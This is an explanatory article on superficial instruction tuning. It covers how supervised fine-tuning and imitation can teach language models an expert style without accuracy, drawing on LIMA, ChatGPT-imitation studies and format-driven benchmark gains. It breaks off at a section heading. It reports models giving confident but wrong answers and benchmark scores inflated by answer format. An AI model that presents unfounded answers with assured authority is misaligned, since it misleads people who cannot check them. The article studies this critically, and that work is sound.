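# Superficial instruction tuning: how models learn to sound expert without the skill, and why people rely on them too much

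## How a language model is taught to answer, and what could go wrong

Superficial instruction tuning is a possible failure in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant partly by training it on examples of good answers. A model trained this way may learn the wording, length and assured tone of the examples without the knowledge or reasoning that made them good. Its answers then read like an expert's but are wrong more often than they appear to be. This matters most when readers cannot easily check the answer, as when a patient asks about a drug or a tenant asks about an eviction notice. Researchers disagree about how common the failure is, and it depends largely on how the developer trains the model.

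### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. OpenAI puts the training text of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, at more than 10 trillion tokens. A model gains a good deal of knowledge about the world by learning to predict such varied text. But the result, called a base model, only continues text. Given a question about a drug, it may produce a second question, because exam papers list questions one after another.

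Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts, each with an example response, and trains the model to reproduce the responses token by token. Training lowers this quantity, the loss:

`L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_before_t)`

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t of the example response, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. The sum runs over the tokens of the response and usually leaves out those of the prompt. A token adds more to the sum the less likely the model rated it, and adds nothing if the model predicted it with certainty. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens in the fine-tuning data count towards the loss, because the developers mask out users' turns, system messages and tool output.

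The formula doesn't mark which tokens matter. For example, an answer about an invented drug might read "For most adults the usual starting dose is 40 mg". If each word or number counts as one token, nine of the ten tokens are phrasing and one gives the dose. Suppose the model at first gives each phrasing token a probability of 0.25 and "40" a probability of 0.05, then trains on many answers about other drugs, all worded alike.

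| | Nine phrasing tokens | The token "40" | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.5 (p = 0.25 each) | 3.0 (p = 0.05) | 15.5 |
| After learning the phrasing | 0.5 (p = 0.95 each) | 3.0 (p = 0.05) | 3.5 |

The loss has fallen by 78%, and the probability of the right dose has not moved.

SFT can teach the model the number as well as the phrasing. Every token has equal weight in the sum, but less probable tokens have a larger effect on training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the push on each example token is proportional to one minus its current probability. Once the phrasing tokens reach 0.95, with "40" still at 0.05, the push on "40" is nineteen times the push on any one of them. Repeated training on this answer will therefore teach the model this dose. If a drug is missing from the examples,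 the model can reuse the phrasing, but it won't have learned the dose unless pretraining supplied it.

Real training data can be more lopsided than the toy case. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, counted the tokens in 1,176 examples about American housing law, each a "Yes" or "No" followed by the statute that settles the question. The citations made up 81% of the loss weight and the answers 5%. In a second set, built from US drug labels, the dose made up 14.9% of the tokens. They then retrained a model on the housing examples so that each answer, citation and stretch of connecting prose counted equally, regardless of length. They tested whether the model ranked states where the answer is yes above states where it is no. A model with no knowledge of the particular state would score 0.5. The untrained model scored 0.56, ordinary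 SFT 0.65 and the rebalanced version 0.77. Ordinary SFT therefore improved the score less than half as much as rebalanced training on the same examples.

Ruan and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. They took solutions that a model had got right, swapped single tokens for the model's next most likely choices, and let it finish the solution from there. If every swap led to a wrong result, they marked the original token as critical. Training Qwen2.5-7B on only the critical tokens, under 12% of the total, raised its average score on eleven benchmarks to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for ordinary SFT and 48.3% with no fine-tuning. For a Llama model, the advantage over ordinary SFT was only half a point. So weighting all tokens equally, as ordinary SFT does, can make training less effective, sometimes by a lot, but the model still learns from it.

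### Variations on the method, and two alternatives

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a broad mixture of instructions and good responses, meant to produce a model that handles requests in general. It can take surprisingly little data. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, chosen for varied questions and a uniform style of answer. Human raters judged the model's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

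In distillation, a "student" model learns from another model, the "teacher." The simplest version is SFT on text written by a stronger teacher, often including its reasoning trace, the steps it writes before the final answer. A student trained this way is called an imitation model. Other versions use more than the teacher's text. Meta's Muse Glimmer team (2026), in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, trained a small model during most of its pretraining to match the teacher's scores for the 256 most likely next tokens. Later, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied target probabilities at each step, which is called on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Ordinary SFT does not, because every prediction starts from someone else's text.

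The loss does not determine which weights change. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the add-on is the product of two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d), and the model computes with W + BA. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the add-on about 131,000, less than 1%. Such methods can compete with full fine-tuning of medical models at much lower cost, according to the review of earlier work in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026). Heimann and Jacob ran their main experiments with LoRA on a single graphics processor. Results also depend on where the add-on is placed. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) got 37.5% on school mathematics problems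 by adapting only the middle layers of a model, against 28% for standard LoRA. Applied papers use terms loosely. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations*, a 2026 review, criticizes authors who write that they pretrained a model when they had fine-tuned an existing one.

In preference training, raters compare two or more responses to a prompt and pick the better one, instead of providing an example answer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, so its scores reflect whatever sways the raters, for good reasons or bad. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, as *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes.

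Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a checker. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write the quantity to maximise as

`J = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))]`

where y is now the model's own attempt, r measures whether the attempt is correct, and the second term, with strength β, holds the model near its starting point p_ref. In the variant they use, the model makes eight attempts at each question, and the algorithm scores each by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Say two of eight attempts at the dosage question reach 40 mg. Each of those scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the tokens of the successes likelier and those of the failures less likely. The eight scores sum to zero, so phrasing that all the attempts share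 gets roughly no net push. That is close to the reverse of the SFT example. The method has its own limits: if all eight attempts fail there is nothing to learn from, and it needs a checker, which exists for arithmetic and computer code but not for most advice.

### Who still relies on supervised fine-tuning alone

The companies with the strongest models publish little more than an outline of their training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning, and mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Neither document reports how much supervised fine-tuning contributes.

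Makers of open models give more detail. Muse Glimmer goes through SFT, on-policy distillation and then RL with both checkers and human feedback. Its developers describe the role of SFT as "task formatting, instruction following, and reasoning style". *Rufus-Air* has eight training stages, starting with SFT and ending with preference training for open-ended answers that no checker can grade. Its developers say SFT is "not merely a warm-up", because it brings out much of the model's ability and sets the baseline that RL builds on. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that moves from SFT to RL with verifiable rewards, and then to twelve specialist models, which the developers distil into one. Criticisms of SFT therefore address only one part of how systems like these are trained.

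Practice differs further from the frontier, and medicine is the best-documented case. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still calls SFT a primary mechanism for teaching structured medical analysis and describes RL as a recent addition. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 35 studies published since 2024. Seven used SFT or a lightweight method such as LoRA, eleven combined fine-tuning with a search of reference documents, and seventeen used search alone.

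*Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, is a typical example. It used LoRA to tune three open models of eight to nine billion parameters on the records of 20,619 patients. It scored the treatment advice partly by BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference text. These measures have the same weakness as the loss. If "400" replaces "40" in the ten-token answer above, nine of the ten tokens still match. Physicians also rated the advice, which is a better safeguard provided they judge the content and not the prose.

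### Style, competence and the argument to be tested

Style here means an answer's length, structure, tone and stated confidence, which a model can copy without any information about whether the answer is right. Competence means the ability to get answers right across a range of tasks, including ones unlike the training examples. A reader can see a model's style in a single answer but cannot judge its competence from one, because the model may have memorised a correct answer.

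The line between style and competence is not always clear. In the housing-law data, every answer gives a verdict followed by its statute, and a lawyer would not accept the verdict without the statute. Heimann and Jacob tried treating the citation as style and trained a model on the verdicts alone. Its verdicts were as good as those from their best method. But when the model had to pick the correct citation from among ten real ones, its success rate was 0.38, against 0.98 for a model trained with the citations included and 0.58 before any training. It seems sensible to count the form of a citation (title, section sign, number in the right place) as style, because anyone can produce it for a statute that does not exist, and to count citing the statute that governs the case as competence.

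With those terms, the argument that gives superficial instruction tuning its importance runs as follows.

1. SFT can transfer style without competence.
2. Readers and raters infer competence from style.
3. People therefore rely on the answers more than the answers' reliability warrants.

The claim is only that SFT can teach a model to sound expert without making it more accurate on new tasks, so one well-measured case is enough to establish it. Refuting it would require showing that models which gain polish from SFT regularly gain accuracy on new tasks too. People often hold a stronger version, that SFT by its nature teaches only style. That version is much easier to refute, and Hou and colleagues have produced strong evidence against it. They used SFT to train models on mathematics, with well-chosen data in the same quantity that RL consumes, and these models did as well as RL-trained ones,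 or better, on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Researchers still need to establish the conditions under which SFT teaches style alone.

An experiment would refute the claim that style sways readers' ratings if it varied the length, tone or confidence of answers, held correctness fixed, and found that ratings did not change. But inferring competence from style is often reasonable, since most people who sound like cardiologists are cardiologists. The inference does harm only where training has made style a less reliable sign of competence. Evidence that a given model's more polished answers are also more accurate would therefore weaken the argument, even if readers judge entirely by polish.

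Superficial training leads to over-reliance only if people have no other way to check the model's answers or do not use the one they have. A programmer, for example, can run the code, and a lawyer can look up the statute. Surveys of trust cannot settle whether people over-rely, because someone who distrusts AI in general may still follow a particular wrong answer. Answering that question requires studies in which people see correct and incorrect advice on cases with known answers, and researchers record what they accept. If people accept incorrect advice less often, by enough that they do no worse than they would have done unaided, the conclusion that they over-rely fails for that group and that task, however superficial the model's training was.

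## Copying the format and style of good answers

The claim that SFT can teach style without competence rests mainly on two studies from 2023. In the first, a small model more than tripled its score on unfamiliar tasks. Learning which answers each task allows could explain nearly all of the gain. In the second, researchers trained models to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the models' answers highly, although the models had gained no measurable knowledge. Both studies used models that are weak by today's standards and contain results that limit the claim.

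### Training on instructions without their meaning

Well before ChatGPT appeared, researchers doubted that models use the content of an instruction. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to place around the sentence pairs. Some contained the right question, some a wrong one, such as whether the text is sports news, and some an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. Given a few labelled examples, models learned as fast with the remark about bonito flakes as with the right question. This held for every model in the study, up to GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

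T0++, a model instruction-tuned on an unusually wide range of datasets, was a partial exception because it did distinguish between the types of template when given no examples. But it still scored 78% when the template contained a question about whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper question. It would have scored about 53% if it had answered the grammar question. Webson and Pavlick warned that "an illusion of instruction following" could mislead ordinary users.

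The prompts still affected the models, but the permitted answers mattered more than the question. Swapping the answer words, so that "no" meant the sentence follows and "yes" meant it doesn't, lowered one model's accuracy by 22 points after 32 examples.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, looked for the same thing in instruction tuning itself. They fine-tuned T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. A normal prompt in their dataset contains a written definition of the task, one or two worked examples, and the item to solve. They altered the prompts in two ways:

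- They stripped the definitions of meaning. One task asks for the middle sentence that makes a short story incoherent, and its definition shrank to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-text answers they deleted the definition entirely.
- They kept the definition but replaced the worked example with one whose answer had the right form and was wrong.

Models trained with stripped definitions did almost as well as those trained with full ones. Wrong examples did no noticeable harm with up to 50 training items per task, and only slight harm at 200. Either way, average word overlap with the reference answers could rise from the untuned model's 22 to about 46.

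These results are easy to overinterpret. In the wrong-example runs, only the demonstration in the prompt was wrong, and the model still learned to produce correct answers. The prompts with stripped definitions still held two good examples, which are often enough for a capable reader to work out a task. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples into the prompts at test time, scores fell, so the tuned models did make some use of the examples. The experiments show that the model could gain a lot from instruction tuning without the meaning of the instructions, but they don't yet show what it gained.

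### What a guesser would score

Kung and Peng looked at the classification tasks, where the answer must be one of a few labels, and compared the tuned model with a program that picks a permitted label at random.

| | Answers that are permitted labels | Exactly right | Right among permitted answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.8% | 47% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% | 44% |
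| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

The last column is the second divided by the first. This ratio is rough because the scores are averages over many tasks and the untuned model may have produced valid labels mostly on the easier items.

An exact-match score depends on whether the answer is a permitted label and whether it is the right one. On tasks the model had never trained on, tuning raised its score from 12.8% to 43%. Before tuning, it mostly failed to give a permitted label. A guesser that picks a permitted label at random scores a little over 40% on these tasks, which have two or three labels each. The tuned model beat the guesser by less than half a point, so its score is no evidence that it had become better at judging the items. Without this comparison, the gain would look like a general ability to follow instructions.

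It does not prove that the model was guessing, since the model may have done well on some tasks and worse than chance on others. The model had also learned to find the permitted labels in the prompt, a modest skill that carries over to new tasks.

Badly formatted answers can also make a model seem less capable than it is. T0, an earlier instruction-tuned model, scored 34% on the same tasks, worse than guessing, because only about 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to those labels, it scored 51%. The tuned T5 scored 47% under the same restriction, so the ranking of the two models reversed.

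Other results in the paper count against the superficial reading. With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52%, more than nine points above the guesser, so larger amounts of SFT data taught it something besides the labels. Format explains nearly all the gain for a small model with very little data, but a smaller share as the data grows. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger OpenAI model, relied on the definitions much more than T5 did. When Kung and Peng tested it with stripped definitions, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on free-text tasks and its accuracy fell from 45.1% to 41.7% on classification, so it must have been using what the definitions said. Kung and Peng tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters and no model with preference training, and they acknowledge that models may already understand instructions to some degree from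 pretraining.

Tolerance of wrong examples is a sign of superficial learning only when the guessing baseline would do as well. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces that all ended in wrong answers. It averaged 63.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.3% after training on correct traces and 56.7% before any training. This test seems more extreme than Kung and Peng's, since the training targets themselves were wrong. However, competition problems can rarely be solved by guessing, so the gain is hard to attribute to knowing the permitted answers.

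### Imitating ChatGPT

The second study dealt with whole answers rather than labels, which are a very simple kind of format. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, on ChatGPT's replies and reported that the results nearly matched the original. Vicuna's developers, for example, put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested whether such claims were true.

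The imitation data consisted of about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of this data. For the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

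The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More imitation data did not raise the ratings, but a larger base model did. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

The imitation models did no better than their base models on benchmarks, and did worse on some. The benchmarks covered exam questions, school mathematics, programming, and short factual questions that people had typed into a search engine (Natural Questions). Gudibande and colleagues got much better results from targeted imitation, in which they trained a model only on ChatGPT answers for the task at hand.

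| Training | Natural Questions, 7B | Natural Questions, 13B | News summaries, 7B | News summaries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Targeted imitation | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on the factual questions and 39.9 on the summaries. Broad imitation did improve the summary scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary. It helped the 7B model almost as much as targeted training did, perhaps because style alone can increase word overlap.

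The models' style became more like ChatGPT's, but their accuracy did not improve. Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. Because ChatGPT's answers to a prompt vary, they also compared those answers with each other to get a rough ceiling on similarity.

| | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
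| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

On lists, the imitation model came within two points of the ceiling. It had fully picked up the authoritative tone after the first 20 million tokens, which makes sense because nearly every training answer uses that tone, while very few contain any particular fact.

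Gudibande and colleagues argue that the answers were rated highly because they were confident and well organised, and because workers without expertise or much time missed the errors. This is plausible, but the study doesn't quite prove it, because the workers judged answers to different prompts from those in the benchmarks, and nobody counted the factual errors in the 255 answers. Some of the praise may have been deserved, since the imitation models were better than their base models at doing what the user asked. For a request such as a list of birthday ideas, a good answer requires little more than that.

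The finding that the model gained no new knowledge is better supported. A model that writes long answers could lose marks on a benchmark that requires a two-word answer, but the researchers scored the exam questions by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. The model did not have to write anything, so a habit of writing long answers could do little to hide what it knew, yet its score still did not rise.

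### One answer, sentence by sentence

The paper prints in full one pair of answers to the question of how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both methods use trial and error to train a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. REINFORCE runs the policy for a while, adds up the reward that follows each action, and makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. Those totals depend heavily on luck, so the updates are noisy. An actor-critic method adds a second learned component, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Training then makes an action by the policy, now called the actor, more likely only if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated, which reduces the noise.

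ChatGPT's answer explains this. It pads the list with function approximation, which REINFORCE can use as well, but the main points are right.

The imitation model's answer has the same structure: an overview, a numbered list of four differences, and a closing paragraph that begins with "Overall". The overview is broadly correct, describing actor-critic methods as combining an actor (the policy) with a critic (the value estimate). But all four differences are wrong.

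| Difference given in the answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Actor-critic uses one critic, REINFORCE a separate critic for each action | Standard REINFORCE has no critic |
| Actor-critic uses one actor, REINFORCE a separate actor for each action | REINFORCE has a single policy, which covers all the actions |
| Actor-critic learns the policy and the actor together, REINFORCE learns them separately | The policy and the actor are the same thing; what an actor-critic method learns together is the actor and the critic |
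| Actor-critic chooses actions by an optimistic value estimate, REINFORCE by the critic's estimate | The actor chooses actions from its own probabilities, the critic's estimate serves to train it and is not optimistic by design, and REINFORCE again has no critic |

The closing paragraph repeats the third mistake. It correctly adds that actor-critic methods can learn faster, and that the best choice depends on the problem, which is true of almost any two methods. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer "completely inaccurate". That is slightly harsh, given the overview, but every explanation of how the two methods differ is wrong, and the answer never mentions the real advantage of actor-critic methods, which is less noisy updates.

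The answer uses the terms an expert would use, such as critic, policy and value function, but gets the relations between them wrong. A reader who knows no reinforcement learning could still have caught one error, since the overview equates the actor with the policy and the third point treats them as two things. Catching the others takes some knowledge of the subject. The researchers picked this single answer, so it illustrates style without competence but can't show how often this happens. The model may have learned to invent such details because its training rewarded it for matching answers that drew on knowledge it lacked.

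### Why targeted imitation worked

For the targeted version, Gudibande and colleagues showed ChatGPT five sample questions with answers at a time and had it write similar ones, until they had about 6,000. Training on these raised the 13B model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, closing seven of the eleven points between it and ChatGPT. Broad imitation, which used many times more text, lowered the score from 20 to 15. The two runs differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference explains the results.

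Gudibande and colleagues emphasise coverage. Many Natural Questions items are about facts such as who sang a song or when a film came out, and the 6,000 generated pairs covered similar topics. The broad data covered the wide range of things people ask a chatbot. In a sample of 50 requests, only 16% were general questions, and the rest were mostly writing, coding and brainstorming. If SFT teaches the facts in its examples and few others, a narrow dataset can cover a useful part of a narrow test, but no affordable dataset covers everything ChatGPT knows. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of LLaMA's pretraining data, and they thought matching ChatGPT in general would take a dataset far closer to that size.

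Answer length probably mattered too. The targeted answers were only a few words long ("Frank Sinatra", "1988"), so almost every token that counted towards the loss was part of a fact. Most tokens in a conversational answer are phrasing.

The test prompt asked for answers of one or two words, and only exact matches counted. The targeted model had been trained to answer this way, while the broad model had been trained to write paragraphs. Some of the fall from 20 to 15 is therefore probably a change in answer style rather than a loss of knowledge, and the paper also suggests that conversational training data may conflict with the benchmarks. Format is a weaker explanation for the rise from 20 to 27, because the prompt included three sample answers that already showed the untuned model how brief to be.

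*From Style to Facts* (2025), a later study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, supports the idea that the format of training text affects how well models learn facts. It tested models fine-tuned on small sets of facts written in different ways. Accuracy was highest when the training text had the same format as the test. Question-and-answer pairs worked best overall, and encyclopedia-style articles were much less effective. Training on questions and answers also helped models fill in blanks in an article, but training on articles did not help them answer questions.

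The figure of 27 may be somewhat inflated. The researchers took their sample questions from the benchmark's own validation set, so the training data resembled the test more closely than most imitators could manage. They discarded duplicate pairs but do not report checking the generated questions against the test questions.

Gudibande and colleagues name three confounders. First, ChatGPT's training data is secret and may have included some of the benchmark questions. This would inflate its scores and make the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT look wider than it is, but it cannot explain why LLaMA failed to improve on its own earlier scores. Second, they used only SFT, although an imitator could also use the stronger model as a rater and train on its preferences. Third, they collected their data by simple methods, and a better choice of questions might have taught the model more. The last two are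 more serious because they leave open the possibility that a better imitator would have succeeded.

### Imitation since 2023

Developers of leading models now treat imitation as a real threat. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in order to acquire Claude's capabilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and does not measure how much competence the copies gained. Researchers have also become more cautious about dismissing imitation. *Imprinting* (2026), a paper on the side effects of distillation, cites Gudibande and colleagues for the point that imitation "does not necessarily recover" the teacher's capabilities, a much weaker claim than calling it a false promise.

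One reason for the change is that imitators now copy reasoning traces as well as finished answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on traces from three commercial systems. Its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark where scores had not moved in the 2023 study, rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3.4%. A score below 1% on elementary problems suggests that the untuned model often failed to give an answer in a form the grader could read, so part of the gain may again come from learning the format. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the traces added little, with scores of 12% to 16% compared with 11% for questions and answers alone.

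The gains can also be large but narrow. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote its own answers and learned from the text of GPT-5.2-chat. The model gained 21 to 41 points on four sets of competition mathematics problems, but less than two points on three other benchmarks covering science questions, health conversations and instruction following.

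In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated facts from skills in a more controlled way. The facts were lookup tables of random digits, which a model can memorise but never infer. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching order. On problems with branching patterns that neither teacher nor student had trained on, students solved 79% if their teacher had the skill and less than 1% if it didn't. Students whose teacher knew extra tables correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about those tables.

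The loss function was largely responsible. In the usual version of this method, the loss weights each possible token by the student's own probability for it, so a correct digit with almost no probability under the student has very little effect on training. When Tang and Yang weighted by the teacher's probabilities instead, much of the factual learning returned. Ordinary SFT is closer to this second version because it trains directly on the teacher's tokens, however low the student's probability for them. This is consistent with the targeted result from 2023 that SFT can teach facts, provided they are in the training text.

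Some recent results still resemble the 2023 finding. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares two students with fewer than a billion parameters, each trained to summarise articles by a different teacher. The student of the better writer scored 76% on three checks of summary quality taken together, against 57% for the other student. On the one check of faithfulness to the article, it scored 73% against 78%, a difference small enough to be chance. In *DistillGuard* (2026), an already capable 7-billion-parameter model imitated a related 14-billion-parameter model. Its conversation score rose from 8.04 to 8.20 out of ten, while its mathematics score fell from 68.4% to 67.8% and its coding score from 94.5% to 91.5%. These changes are small and come from one model, so they add little support to the 2023 finding.

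Contamination now complicates the optimists' evidence too. Gudibande and colleagues worried that ChatGPT might have seen the test questions, which would have made its imitators look worse. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) shows that a teacher trained on a benchmark can pass part of its advantage on to its students, even when they train on unrelated text. One small model rose from 25.3% to 29.8% on GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions where random guessing would get 25%. So when a student improves on a benchmark that its teacher may have trained on, some of the improvement may not reflect general competence.

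Researchers now check whether gains from RL, as well as SFT, come only from learning a format. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write practical instructions, applied the same training recipe to one model at different stages of its pretraining. If a gain comes only from learning a format, a barely pretrained model should gain about as much as a fully pretrained one. The gains from RL did not fit this pattern, growing from about 4 points at an early stage to 20 at the end. The gains from SFT stayed between 3 and 5 points throughout, which is consistent with format learning but doesn't rule out other explanations.

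*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) is the closest successor to Kung and Peng's guessing test. Researchers often train models on mathematics with RL and then report that the models also improved on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. The programs that grade these questions tend to look for the answer inside a typeset box, and mathematics training teaches models to put it there. Lyu regraded the outputs of four pairs of models, before and after RL, with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. The average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from format. When language models that could not see the answer key read the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

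The size of the effect depends on the grader and the model. With a grader that already checks for answers outside the box, format accounted for 56% of the gain. Lyu also tested a pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training recipe, and format accounted for almost none of the gain there. Before RL, the 32B model already put its answers in the box when the prompt asked for it, so there was little formatting for RL to improve.

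## Does fine-tuning only bring out what pretraining taught?

The 2023 imitation models may have failed because fine-tuning adds little to any model. Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes exam papers, forum threads, encyclopedia articles and much else, and on this view the model mainly learns from fine-tuning which kind of text to write.

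People conclude from the superficial alignment hypothesis that fine-tuning adds little information to a model, and also that a fine-tuned model only sounds competent. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 32B, an open base model that solved fewer than 30% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of a short paragraph, raised its score to 72.2%. A program that small can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model's ability was real, but nearly all of it must have come from pretraining.

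Whether light tuning produces a competent model therefore depends largely on what the base model could already do. Even if the hypothesis is true, that alone is not evidence that SFT produces style without competence.

### What LIMA showed

If later training mostly selects a format, then "a rather small set of examples" should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this with LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. To keep the answers alike in style, they limited those from the forum site Stack Exchange to 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any in the first person. They also wrote 200 answers themselves, many of which acknowledge the question before answering it.

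Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer, or found neither significantly better, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with an older OpenAI model. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52 times as many examples, which suggests that the quantity of SFT data matters less than developers had assumed.

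Nearly all of this evidence is preference ratings. Zhou and colleagues reported no scores on benchmarks with known answers. Their closest check on content was to read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They judged that 88% met the requirements of the prompt and that half were excellent. Crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time, but raters who all respond to good presentation would agree as well. LIMA is good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a format people like, but weak evidence that 1,000 are enough to bring out a model's full ability.

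### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing a base model with its tuned version one token at a time. Their method has three steps:

1. Give a question to the tuned model and let it write a full answer, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question and the answer so far, and record how it ranks every possible next token.
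3. Look up the rank of the token that the tuned model chose. If the base model ranks it first, the position is unshifted. Second or third place makes it marginal, and anything lower makes it shifted.

They ran this on 1,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and its chat version, which had both SFT and preference training. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%, so only 7.8% were shifted. The share of shifted positions was similarly low for two models tuned by SFT alone.

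The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. Some opened an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello"), some started a list ("Here", "1"), and others introduced a caution, a refusal or a closing reminder ("However", "sorry", "Remember"). In an answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and most details of the dog's weight and length were unshifted.

The likely reason is that a bare question could come from a forum or an exam paper, and a base model has no context to distinguish them. After the words "Thank you for asking! The", the text can only be an answer, and the base model can continue it fluently. This also explains why the two models differ most at the start. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's five most likely tokens.

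If a few opening words are enough, a prompt should be able to supply them. Lin and colleagues wrote one, called URIAL, with general instructions and three examples in the style of a chatbot. They scored answers to 1,000 instructions on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factuality. With this prompt and no change to their weights, strong base models matched or beat their tuned versions.

The token counts are less conclusive than they look because, like the SFT loss, they weight every token equally. In the earlier ten-token dosage answer, nine tokens could be unshifted even though the two models predicted different doses. The base model also always continues from the tuned model's text, so it never has to start a solution itself or recover from its own bad start. A high share of unshifted tokens shows that the base model can follow a good answer, which is easier than producing one.

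### Style levels off before reasoning does

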